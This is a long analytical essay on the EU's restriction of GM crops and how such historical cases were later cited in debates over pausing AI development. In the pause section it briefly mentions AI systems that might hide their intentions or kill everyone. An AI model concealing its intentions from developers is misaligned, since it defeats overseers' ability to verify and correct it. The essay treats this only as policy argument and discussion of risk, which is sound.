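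No law required the supermarkets to do this, but labelling rules made the decision easier. The EU requires a label on any food with GM material, except for accidental traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient. A manufacturer could avoid this unpopular label by buying a different ingredient. Even in Spain, the country most open to the technology, most food manufacturers have removed GM ingredients to avoid the label, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

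### The moratorium and the trade dispute

The EU approved MON810 maize in 1998, after ten of the fifteen member states voted in favour, one voted against and four abstained. Approvals stopped later that year. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg jointly declared that they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. This de facto moratorium had no statutory basis.

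The EU then wrote the stricter rules. Directive 2001/18 requires an environmental risk assessment of each crop, limits each approval to ten years and obliges companies to monitor the crop afterwards. Two regulations in 2003 covered GM food and animal feed, labelling and traceability. Even then, governments could not agree to restart approvals. Scott's *No lifting of Euro GM ban, yet* reports that in December 2003 a committee split six to six, with three abstentions, on allowing imports of a maize from the Swiss company Syngenta. The European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the maize on its own authority in May 2004, which ended the moratorium. Green members of the European Parliament called this way of deciding undemocratic, but the Commission rejected the charge, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission rejects Greens' criticism of 'undemocratic' GM authorisations* (2004).

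The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had operated a general moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003 and had therefore unduly delayed its decisions. The panel also found that bans by six individual countries were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not rule on whether GM crops were safe or dispute the EU's right to approve each one before sale.

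The ruling changed little on European farms. The moratorium was already over, and governments had shown they would defend each other's national bans. In June 2005 the Commission asked ministers to make Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg lift their restrictions on eight authorised GM products. Ministers voted down all eight proposals, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005).

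### How a vote without a result keeps a crop out

A company that wants to sell a GM crop in the EU applies through a national authority. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the crop's risks to people, animals and, if farmers are to grow it in Europe, the environment. If EFSA's opinion is favourable, the Commission drafts a decision within three months. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft in a standing committee and, if that vote is inconclusive, in a higher appeal committee. Ministers in the Council used to hold this second vote.

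Approval requires a qualified majority, in which countries with more people count for more, and so does rejection. Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015), in *EU Member States’ Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*, write the test for approval as:

Q = sum over all countries of (weight × vote), with approval if Q reaches the threshold

A country's vote is 1 if it supports the crop and 0 if it opposes it, abstains or stays away. An abstention therefore makes approval harder, and because rejection has the same kind of threshold, it makes rejection harder too. The Council's 2014 vote on a maize called 1507 shows the result, using the weights that Smart and colleagues list:

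| Vote on maize 1507, 2014 | Countries | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| For | 5 | 77 |
| Abstaining | 4 | 65 |
| Against | 19 | 210 |
| Needed to approve or to reject | | 260 of 352 |

Opponents outnumbered supporters by almost four to one and still fell 50 votes short. Germany, which abstained, had 29 of those votes.

The official term for a vote without a qualified majority for or against is "no opinion". Smart and colleagues examined 118 votes on 50 GM crops between 2003 and 2015 and found one qualified majority in the standing committee and none at the higher level. The Commission counted none in its own review, *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015). No-opinion results are very unusual in the EU, where only 82 of 1,946 standing-committee votes across all subjects ended that way in 2012.

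After a vote of "no opinion", the Commission may approve the crop itself, and it regularly does so for imports. It also still renews old permits, including one for a GM maize on 29 June 2026, according to Biosafety Clearing-House's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1417* (2026). The European Parliament can object to an authorisation but cannot stop it. It had passed 36 objections by May 2019, according to Greens/EFA's *Thirty six objections and counting* (2019).

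The Commission has usually not acted on applications to grow GM crops in Europe. Maize 1507 and Syngenta's Bt11, both insect-resistant, had been waiting for a decision since 2005 when member states voted on them again in 2017. EFSA had found both as safe as conventional maize, according to European Biotechnology's *EU nations go on blocking GM crops*. Most countries voted against them but again fell short of a qualified majority, and the Commission has never authorised either for cultivation. An EU court had ruled in 2013 that the Commission had failed to act on maize 1507, and the Commission admitted in its 2015 review that it was not allowed to put such decisions off indefinitely.

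The only genetically modified crop approved for cultivation after 1998 was Amflora, a potato with altered starch for industrial use. The Commission approved it in 2010, but Eriksson, Sagi and colleagues (2019) note that it later left the market. Its maker, the German company BASF, had given up on the European market by 2012.

The 2015 opt-out law lets a government ban a crop that the EU has authorised, provided that its reasons do not concern health or environmental risk, which EFSA still assesses. A country can cite farm policy or the social effects on its countryside, for instance. The Commission hoped to break the deadlock, expecting that governments free to ban a crop at home would stop blocking it for others. Seventeen countries adopted bans, and partial bans in Belgium and the United Kingdom brought the total to nineteen of the twenty-eight member states. In the 2017 vote, most of them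 still opposed allowing the crops anywhere in the EU.

### One maize and twenty million tonnes of soy

The area planted with MON810 has shrunk even where it is legal. In 2013 farmers grew it on 148,660 hectares in Spain, Portugal, the Czech Republic, Romania and Slovakia. By 2023 the area had fallen to 48,225 hectares. It rose to 70,317 the next year, with 69,411 in Spain and 906 in Portugal.

Drought explains part of the fall, because Spanish farmers planted less maize of any kind. The limited usefulness of MON810 explains the rest. Guerrero calls the crop obsolete and says that farmers choose it only where the corn borer is a serious pest, mainly in the Ebro valley in the northeast. Guerrero expected Spain to grow almost 70,000 hectares of it in 2025, when the country had 332,934 hectares of maize, according to the regional government of Aragon. On these figures, about four fifths of Spanish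 maize was conventional, although the law allowed farmers to plant MON810.

The EU was due to import 19.5 million tonnes of soybean meal in the 2025/26 season, after 20.6 million the year before, according to eFeedLink's *EU to receive nearly 20 million tonnes of soybean meal in 2025/26* (2026). Most of this comes from countries where nearly all soybeans are GM. An estimated 83% of the EU's feed imports in 2013 were GM soy from Brazil, Argentina, the United States and Paraguay, if those countries sent Europe the same mix they grew. This estimate multiplies each country's share of the imports by the GM share of its soybean land, using figures from the Commission's review.

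Livestock farmers could have bought non-GM feed, but it cost about €40 a tonne more under long-term contracts and up to €100 more for immediate delivery. Replacing 20 million tonnes a year would cost an extra €0.8 billion to €2 billion, and probably more, because demand on that scale would quickly exhaust the supply. The European Parliament rejected a 2015 Commission proposal to let countries ban GM feed as well. Europeans have thus refused to grow GM crops, at little cost, but have kept using them as feed, which would be expensive to replace.

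### What the yield studies found

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, is the best-known estimate of what farmers gain from GM crops. It pools 147 studies from many countries that used farm surveys or field trials to compare GM with conventional crops. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22%, cut pesticide use by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%.

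Profit rises by a much larger percentage than yield because it is what remains after costs. A farmer who sells €100 of maize and spends €70 growing it earns €30. If the harvest grows by 20% and costs stay the same, the farmer earns €50, two thirds more. Readers can tell little about the sum at stake from such a percentage unless they also know the original margin.

Applying these averages to Europe would be a mistake, because yield gains in the pooled studies were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones. Indian cotton farmers with little effective insecticide can lose much of their crop to caterpillars, so they benefit greatly from a plant that kills the insects. French and German farmers usually have other ways to control pests, and many of their fields have few corn borers. The gain would also have depended on which crops a country grew, since insect-resistant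 crops raised yields by about 25% and weedkiller-tolerant ones by only about 9%.

Critics also argue that the comparisons may overstate the benefit of the inserted gene. More skilled farmers may adopt new seed first, and seed companies tend to put new genes into their best varieties. The US National Academies, in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found that the traits reduced losses where pests were severe but found no sign that they had made American yields grow faster over the long run. Pesticide savings also depend on the trait. Perry, Ciliberto and colleagues (2016) studied American farms over more than a decade and found that growers of insect-resistant maize used 11% less insecticide, while growers of glyphosate-tolerant soybeans used 28% more herbicide than other soybean farmers.

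Evidence from Spain is the most relevant to Europe. Gómez-Barbero, Berbel and Rodríguez-Cerezo (2008) surveyed farmers in three provinces and found that Bt maize yielded about 12% more than conventional maize in Zaragoza, in the Ebro valley, but the difference was not statistically significant in the other two. According to a report described in eComercio Agrario's *El cultivo de maíz Bt en España*, Bt maize added 1.76 million tonnes to production between 1998 and 2021. That is about 73,000 tonnes a year, equal to 2% of Spain's 2025 maize harvest.

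### What European farmers lost

In *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (2011), Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated that EU farmers lost €443 million to €929 million a year because of restrictions on GM maize, cotton, soya, oilseed rape and sugar beet. Farmers outside the EU already grew all five. The researchers assumed that European farmers would plant each crop only where it solved a real problem with pests or weeds, and multiplied those areas by the extra margin per hectare.

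The EU then had about 500 million people, so farmers lost roughly €0.90 to €1.90 a year per resident. These lost margins were less than 2% of what the EU paid in farm subsidies. By comparison, Jarvis and colleagues estimate that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost €36 to €96 per German.

The true figure could be lower, since the calculation depends on buyers paying as much for GM crops as for conventional ones. This is a reasonable assumption for maize, because much European maize is fed to animals whose owners already buy GM soy, but a poor one for sugar, which goes into branded food. Farmers would also have had to pay for buffer strips or separate storage to protect neighbours who sold non-GM crops.

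The loss could also be higher, because Park and colleagues counted only existing crops. They expected it to grow as farmers elsewhere took up new ones. Europe also lost some of the industry that might have bred crops for its own conditions. Smart and colleagues say that biotechnology firms moved research to countries where they were more likely to sell the results. Guerrero expects no new GM crops from Spanish developers within five years, because developers cannot be sure they will be allowed to sell them. Nobody has a good estimate of what this research would have produced. There is similar uncertainty about the supersonic aircraft that might have followed Concorde, except that GM crops have made money for farmers elsewhere.

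### Golden Rice

The largest losses that economists attribute to opposition to GM crops fell on people outside Europe. In 2000, researchers in Switzerland and Germany announced the first version of Golden Rice, which has added genes that make its grains produce beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in countries where poor families eat little except rice.

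In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman asked why India had not approved Golden Rice. They treated approval as an investment that a government can make now or postpone. Since approval is hard to reverse and more information may arrive, a sensible government waits until the expected benefits exceed the costs by some margin. From their estimate of the health benefits, Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that the other perceived costs must have been at least $199 million a year for about a decade to justify the wait. They estimated that the delay led to the loss of 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone.

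Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that Indian farmers could have grown Golden Rice from the early 2000s. Critics such as the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover say it was not ready. The first version contained little beta-carotene. A much better one followed in 2005, but in later field trials the rice yielded less than the local varieties it would have replaced. If the rice became usable ten years later than Wesseler and Zilberman assumed, most of the 1.4 million lost life years drop out of their estimate, though strict rules on field trials may themselves have slowed the breeding.

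Opponents did stop golden rice later, when technical problems no longer explained the delay. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court there halted it in 2024 after farmers' groups and Greenpeace petitioned against it. Europe's share of the blame is hard to establish. European campaigners helped to make GM food suspect around the world, and some poor countries feared losing European customers for their exports, but India and the Philippines made their own decisions.

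### Who would have gained, and who fought

Spain is the one European country with a long record of growing genetically modified crops. Matty Demont and Eric Tollens (2004) estimated that Bt maize produced €15.5 million of benefits there between 1998 and 2003, with two thirds going to farmers and a third to seed companies. Farmers planted about 25,000 hectares a year, so this comes to roughly €100 per hectare. Consumers gained nothing noticeable because the harvest was too small to affect prices.

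Monsanto owned many of the most valuable traits, but in 2013 it announced that it would stop seeking approval to grow new GM crops in the EU, which it called "effectively a conventional seed market", according to ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013). It could still sell ordinary seed to Europeans and earn money from its traits in the Americas. Livestock companies depended on GM crops but already imported what they needed. Farmers outside the areas with corn borers had little to gain, and those who wanted GM seed faced the threat of activists destroying their crops, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), a reposted American government text that accuses campaigners of "fear mongering".

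Supermarkets and food manufacturers had even less reason to join in, because a retailer that stocked GM food would save a little on ingredients and risk a boycott. The restrictions also created businesses that profit from them. In *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), ARGE Gentechnik-frei, the trade association for Austrian producers of food labelled GM-free, supports a lawsuit against the EU's newest and looser rules.

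### Precaution, protection and distrust

European governments justify their caution by the precautionary principle, which permits action against a possible danger before the science is settled. The principle shaped the laws but explains the votes poorly. According to the Commission's 2015 review, the objections governments raised were mostly not scientific. Smart and colleagues found that a country's identity predicted its vote, while the type of crop and its purpose had no apparent effect. Austria voted against every crop at the higher level, and the Netherlands voted for every one. If governments were weighing the dangers of each plant, they would probably treat maize to be grown in Spain differently from soybeans imported for animal feed.

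Refusing to grow GM crops while accepting GM imports can be consistent if the objection is environmental, because pollen from a field can reach a neighbour's crop, whereas ground soybean meal cannot grow. But someone who thinks GM food is unhealthy has no good reason to accept millions of tonnes of it as feed.

The restrictions were probably not disguised protectionism, although American officials have often called them that. European companies did have some economic reason to favor restrictions, since they were strong in pesticides and had less to gain from plants that needed fewer of them. But the EU let in soybeans, by far the most important GM import, and obstructed European firms such as BASF and Syngenta along with Monsanto. It also denied its farmers the seed their American competitors used while importing those competitors' harvest, which a government trying to protect its farmers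 would be unlikely to do.

Distrust explains the history better. The campaign grew quickly just after BSE had discredited food regulators, and it targeted an unlabelled product that came from a large foreign company and offered shoppers no benefit. An EU survey in 2010 found that people saw no benefit in GM food and thought it probably unsafe. The labelled tomato paste, which was cheaper, had sold well at first. This distrust is still a concern about danger, but it is mostly a judgement about the people who vouch for a product, so scientific reassurance from those people does little to change it.

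### Gene editing and the law of 2026

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules cover plants made with newer forms of mutagenesis, including gene editing. Older methods that use radiation or chemicals remained exempt because of their long safety record. A plant with a single known change made with CRISPR therefore needed an EU authorisation, while a plant with thousands of unknown mutations caused by radiation could be sold without one.

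The Commission proposed separate rules in July 2023, but they nearly failed under the same voting requirement that had blocked GM crops. Approval required at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. In June 2024, 18 countries supported the rules, but they represented only 62% of the population, according to the news platform Nordot. Three countries abstained and six opposed the plan, including Hungary, whose constitution bans GM organisms in farming.

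Council negotiators reached a provisional deal with the European Parliament on 3 December 2025. By the time the Council voted on 21 April 2026, Poland had switched to supporting it and Romania to opposing it, according to the Council's minutes. Poland has about 8% of the EU's population and Romania about 4%, so support rose to roughly 66%, just enough to pass. Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026.

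The law divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once a national authority has verified this, the law treats them as ordinary plants, and food made from them needs no GM label. All other edited plants are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation, through the same committees and votes as other GM crops. The law does not cover animals or microorganisms.

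At Parliament's request, category 1 excludes plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce their own insecticide, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Those two traits made GM crops successful in the Americas. The law's supporters often mention other plants, such as low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and maize that survives drought.

The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but edited plants remain under the old GM regime until its rules apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The Commission must still decide what information breeders have to provide for category 1. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to strike down the law and that a group that includes German organic breeders has filed a separate case. Both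 cases were new in September.

According to SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the suit, Slovakia argues that the 2018 ruling makes every edited plant a GM organism, so the old safeguards must apply. This argument looks weak, because the court was interpreting a 2001 directive, which legislators can change. An argument from the precautionary principle, which is in the EU's treaties, might be stronger. Slovakia's position also shows that opinion can harden. Its farmers grew MON810 in 2013, and in 2015 it was one of the nine countries that chose not to ban GM cultivation.

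Supporters of gene editing were much better organised than supporters of GM crops had been. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 European farming and food organisations supported the law. Many European breeders could expect to use the technique themselves, and farmers everywhere face drought and disease, whereas only some have corn borers. It still took these groups eight years after the court's ruling to get the law approved.

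### The five questions for modified crops in Europe

Europe's restriction of GM crops, which advocates of an AI pause cite as a decision, was a mixture of decisions and evasions. The five governments that declared the moratorium in 1999 acted openly, as did the countries that opted out in 2015, when estimates of the cost were already available. The long wait of maize 1507 owes more to inaction than to a decision, since no qualified majority ever rejected it and the Commission left the file open. Market rejection mattered too. Even full legal approval would not have put GM bread on the shelves in 1999, and the breeders and traders who are suing over the new law attribute the near absence of GM crops to "opposition from consumers and the market", according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*.

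The measured loss from restricting genetically modified crops is small, less than €1 billion a year across the EU for the crops that existed in 2011. Conventional seed and pesticides were a good substitute on most European farms. The losses from holding back Golden Rice may have been far more serious, but they fell on children in Asia, who had no say in European policy.

Farmers and seed companies would have shared most of the gain from growing genetically modified crops in Europe, but neither group fought very hard for it. Monsanto retreated in 2013, giving up what was a minor market for the company.

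Other countries adopted GM crops. Brazil, Argentina and the United States built large export industries on GM soybeans, and the area China planted with GM crops grew by 79% in 2025. European livestock farmers benefited by buying these soybeans, much as Italy bought electricity from French reactors. The EU's food supply did not suffer, though the EU may have fallen behind in plant biotechnology.

Europe's restrictions on growing transgenic crops have lasted more than 25 years. They survived a defeat at the World Trade Organization and repeated findings by the EU's own scientists that the crops were safe, which suggests that weak evidence of danger alone will not end them. But no crop offering a very large gain has yet tested them. The EU loosened its rules on gene editing when the technique became more useful to European breeders and the plants harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. Legislators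 kept the old restrictions on weedkiller tolerance and built-in insecticides, so the crops that Europeans first objected to in the 1990s are still outside the new exemption.

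## How the cases became an argument for pausing AI, 2022 to 2025

In 2022 a few researchers who feared advanced AI began to collect cases such as the restrictions on reactors, sonic booms and GM crops as evidence that societies could stop AI too. The wish to give up dangerous technologies was older. The computer scientist Bill Joy called for "relinquishment" in a famous essay of 2000, as Matthijs Maas recalls on Verfassungsblog. But according to Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), people worried about AI risk almost never demanded immediate strict rules before 2022, and such demands were commonplace by 2023.

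### Katja Grace's argument

Grace published her essay in December 2022 for readers who already thought AI might kill everyone but dismissed slowing it down as futile or extreme. She used "slowing down" to mean anything from cutting the field's funding to halting some kinds of work until researchers were confident that work was safe.

She first observes that the world builds hardly any of the machines it could, though this proves little by itself because most would be useless. She then lists about ten kinds of technology that she guesses are valuable, but where research or use is drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. From this she infers that economic forces are weaker than people think, and that people make real choices about technology.

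The argument depends on the list of cases, which is uneven. It includes nuclear power, GM food, geoengineering, fracking, recreational drugs and weapons of mass destruction, though Grace adds that the weapons may not be useful. In medicine, she says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The death toll shows how much harm the disease did, but the value lost to the ban depends on whether a vaccine would have worked, which the ban prevented anyone from finding out.

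Human genetic engineering may be her best example. Many countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. The restraint is international and deliberate, but the incentive to pursue the technology is weaker than it looks, because a country would have to wait decades for the children to grow up and no company would own their talents.

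Grace also describes valuable technologies that nobody was trying to stop. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illness was still killing Americans in large numbers. The case suggests that large benefits do not guarantee that a technology will be developed, but it is not evidence of whether people can hold one back on purpose.

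Her impression is that countries with quite different cultures have often converged on similar caution. This fits human cloning much better than nuclear power or GM crops. France and Italy, for example, went in opposite directions on nuclear power, as did Spain and Austria on GM crops.

### A machine that would ruin its builders

The same essay also makes an argument without relying on historical cases. If a kind of AI would probably destroy whoever built it, it has no value to them, and economic forces would push them to build it only by mistake. Grace compares building it to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because almost nobody would gain from it.

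She illustrates the point with a game between two rivals, each of which either builds the machine or passes. Building costs 1 unit. If only one side builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a chance *p* of a disaster that costs both sides 10. Her assumptions give one side these average payoffs:

| | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
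| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| Pass | 0 | −10 |

In Grace's own example, *p* is 50%. Building alone yields −1 and passing yields 0, so each side should pass if it expects the other to pass. If it expects the other to build, it should build too, because −6 is better than −10. Solving for *p* shows that both sides should always build when the risk is below 45% and never build when it is above 90%. Between those values, each should do what it expects the other to do. The thresholds come from invented numbers, and Grace points out that human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as losing the price of a research programme. But they show why two people who agree about the rewards of AI can disagree about whether there is a race if they estimate the risk differently.

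The historical cases matter when developers think the danger is low or expect to profit before it arrives, because a company that was sure its product would kill its own staff would stop without needing the example of nuclear power.

### Maas's survey and the problem of worse technologies

Four months before Grace's essay, Maas had surveyed a much wider range of cases. Some were long delays. Weaving was five thousand years old when the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. In other cases, governments dropped projects they had seriously considered. Most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began were abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was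 never built.

An obvious objection is that some of these technologies were worse than the alternatives. Maas says that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and suited a taste for touring. But touring requires range, and the batteries of the time provided little. Nuclear-powered aircraft raised fears of accidents, but they were also very expensive, which alone might have ended them.

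The reply is that engineers improve whatever they work on, so a technology may be worse today because people neglected it earlier. That could be true of electric cars, but they still would not be a case of restraint, since no one gave them up out of fear of what they might do. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate, and attributes only a few of the cases to genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

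The abandoned weapons programmes are better evidence of choice, but their value was military. Many governments that gave up the bomb had a nuclear-armed ally, which was a partial substitute. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that states can forgo power than that companies can forgo profit. Maas does not treat it as a blueprint. AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, including a long period of development with nothing to sell and a single institution in control of the work.

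### The three cases that AI Impacts studied

Grace and Maas listed cases, while the Resisted Technological Temptations Project at AI Impacts set out to examine cases one at a time and record how much value someone gave up and why. Its definition of a resisted temptation excludes cases where people held back for fear of harming themselves, so a company that refused to build a machine that would kill its own staff would not qualify. The project is therefore relevant to Grace's historical argument but not to her argument from self-interest.

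Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases. AI Impacts gives the value at stake only to the nearest power of ten:

| Case | Estimated value | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, and local opposition that grew into national movements |
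| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives, for Covid-19 alone | Review boards take the blame for harm in a trial but not for delay |

Heninger's separate estimate of $16 billion a year for using American reactors instead of coal falls just outside the range for nuclear power. The other two figures are hundreds of times larger and much more speculative.

**Geoengineering.** AI Impacts examined one method, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. It would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and its global benefits by mid-century might be a thousand times that. It could also shift rainfall, damage the ozone layer and leave the world dependent on a programme it could not safely stop.

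Resistance to geoengineering began among scientists, who published only one or two papers a year on it until 2006. That year Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor tests remained difficult, and Heninger counts two attempts after 2010, neither of which went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so governments rarely funded it, and when researchers proposed an experiment, environmental groups worked with indigenous groups to stop it. Governments then declined to use geoengineering because nobody had shown it was safe, which would have required experiments.

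Geoengineering is the only one of the three cases in which opponents held back the research itself, which is what an AI pause would have to do. But most of the benefit is still to come, so the world has not yet given up much of the $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The norm is also weakening. In April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. The release was tiny compared with a programme costing billions, but the taboo among scientists evidently did not stop an entrepreneur. By July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment was reporting growing interest in geoengineering as the climate warmed, and warning of new ecological and security threats.

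A challenge trial is faster than an ordinary vaccine trial because researchers infect the volunteers instead of waiting to see who catches the disease. In the United States, these trials need approval from an institutional review board, a type of ethics committee Congress established in 1974. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018, but the first one for a Covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines through ordinary trials.

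Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts thinks challenge trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* says approval several months earlier could have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Both estimates depend on factories having doses ready at the earlier date.

The refusal of Covid-19 human challenge studies was less uniform than it appears in the table. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, describes three major efforts to set up such studies in 2020 and 2021 and says that the institutions weighed risk and benefit differently. The risk to volunteers was not low, because the disease was new and could kill. Institutions that refused were also choosing a slower way to get the same vaccine, which is easier than giving up vaccines.

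### Norms, accidents and blame

Korzekwa's main lesson from the three cases is that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when the law supports them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the FDA would have risked much more than a fine, because doctors would have shunned it and it might not have survived. Korzekwa hopes that building AI in defiance of regulations could come to seem equally villainous.

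Accidents help sustain such norms. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa cannot tell how much these events caused the opposition and how much they just gave existing opponents a memorable example. The public's reaction is also hard to steer. Much of the public took Chernobyl as an argument against having any reactors, though it was a good argument for designing them responsibly.

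Because regulators get more blame for harm than credit for benefits, Korzekwa suggests considering something like review boards for AI, so that the people who gain by going ahead don't make the decisions about safety. Such a board would be useful only if it could recognise dangerous work. Inspectors can see that a company is building a reactor, but a data centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

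Korzekwa's main doubt is that perhaps nobody could have captured enough of the value to be strongly tempted, and Heninger's figures for geoengineering show how serious that doubt is. A large country that acted alone would gain about $10 billion a year, between 0.1% and 1% of the benefit to the world. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less, and an oil company that tried to cool the planet might lose customers in a backlash.

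Drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so a quicker method should interest them. Governments subsidise solar panels and pay for obesity research, which suggests that they value benefits they cannot sell. But these incentives are much smaller than the trillions in the table.

### Whether a long pause needs a police state

By September 2023 the argument had moved from whether anyone could slow AI to how long a pause could last. Many of the positions appeared in the *AI Pause Debate 2023*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people worried about AI. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite pause, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He and colleagues at Mechanize later argued that only replaceable technologies can be stopped.

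Barnett saw the precedents as a warning. He described three ways an indefinite pause might arise. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause, much as Germany's three-month suspension of older nuclear reactors in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. Or they could add rules until development was legal but impractical, as happened with American reactors. Barnett thought a temporary pause would probably be extended, because no developer could prove that a new system was not hiding its intentions.

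He doubted that such a pause could last more than a few decades without a world government, and probably a police state. Countries have never managed to abolish tax havens, and the reward for breaking an AI pause would be much greater. Enforcement would also get harder every year. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, at that rate they would return to their original price in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would lower the cost of training further, and a government could prevent them only by policing what researchers tell each other.

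Heninger replied in October 2023 with the essay for AI Impacts that compares a stall in AI to the stall in American reactors, which lasted about half a century without a police state. Heninger thinks regulation could also stall AI, because innovation in most industries depends on a few cities that combine money, talent and the rule of law. If regulation destroys one of these clusters, the cluster usually does not reappear in another country. A few companies also control key stages of the supply chain for advanced chips, so a government would not have to watch everyone.

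The two disagree mainly about what happens to costs during a pause. Barnett extends existing trends, whereas Heninger expects progress in algorithms to slow dramatically once capital and talent leave. The history of nuclear power favours Heninger, since reactors stopped getting cheaper around the time opposition and regulation grew. Heninger's argument applies less clearly to chips, because people would go on improving them for phones, games and scientific computing even if no one could train a larger AI.

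Heninger says that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. But France, South Korea and China kept building nuclear plants, so nuclear construction did not pause globally. Heninger's better evidence is that new plants still use reactor types developed by 1970. A worldwide stall in design would be a closer precedent for AI, since advocates of a pause mostly want to stop the development of more capable systems, not the use of existing ones. But countries content with the old reactor types had little reason to invent new ones, so regulation may explain only part of the stall.

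Heninger admits that there is much less evidence for a pause of a thousand years. He doubts that a police state would last that long either, because any institution has to persuade each new generation to maintain it.

A reader commenting on AI Impacts' essay objected that politicians would find AI harder to refuse than nuclear power because it pays off much faster. A company can train and release a system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later. The reply was that few policymakers expected AI to make economies grow by 20% a year, and that a gain of perhaps one percentage point was comparable to what societies had turned down before. This may have been a fair description of policymakers in 2023, but it is a weak defence of a long pause because it works only while they underestimate what they are giving up.

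### Ability without wisdom

Nuclear power is an awkward precedent for people who want to halt AI, because many of them think restricting nuclear power was a mistake. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The supplement's *Can a technology really be stopped?* says that onerous rules essentially destroyed the American nuclear industry, and that the FDA kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones. It also mentions housing, childcare and the licensing of hair stylists.

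On this view, the cases prove that societies can stop technologies, and whether they chose well is a separate question. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be "tragic and absurd" to use that ability on medicine and energy but not on a technology that would kill everyone. They want a narrow ban that would leave existing chatbots in use and allow supervised medical AI, and they suggest speeding up other fields to compensate. They reply to people who point to AI's benefits that no one can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills its users. This reply repeats Grace's second argument and persuades only people who already accept the danger.

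The distinction between ability and wisdom is sound, and it lets someone who regrets the loss of cheap nuclear power cite the case without contradiction. But several of the examples are weak evidence that a society can restrain a technology when money is at stake, because some people gain from the restrictions and have good reason to defend them. Licensing protects established hair stylists from competition, and limits on building raise the value of existing homes. It is less obvious who would profit from a halt to AI.

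Overregulation also tends to block good things along with bad. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the view that regulation predictably fails in this way. His example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he says had no major accident after its creation in 1975 because it let no plant be built until 2023. Both claims are wrong, since Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and utilities finished many reactors in the following decade. The general point still holds, and it suggests that a broad, clumsy halt has better precedents than the narrow one that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

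### Whether anyone has to have chosen it

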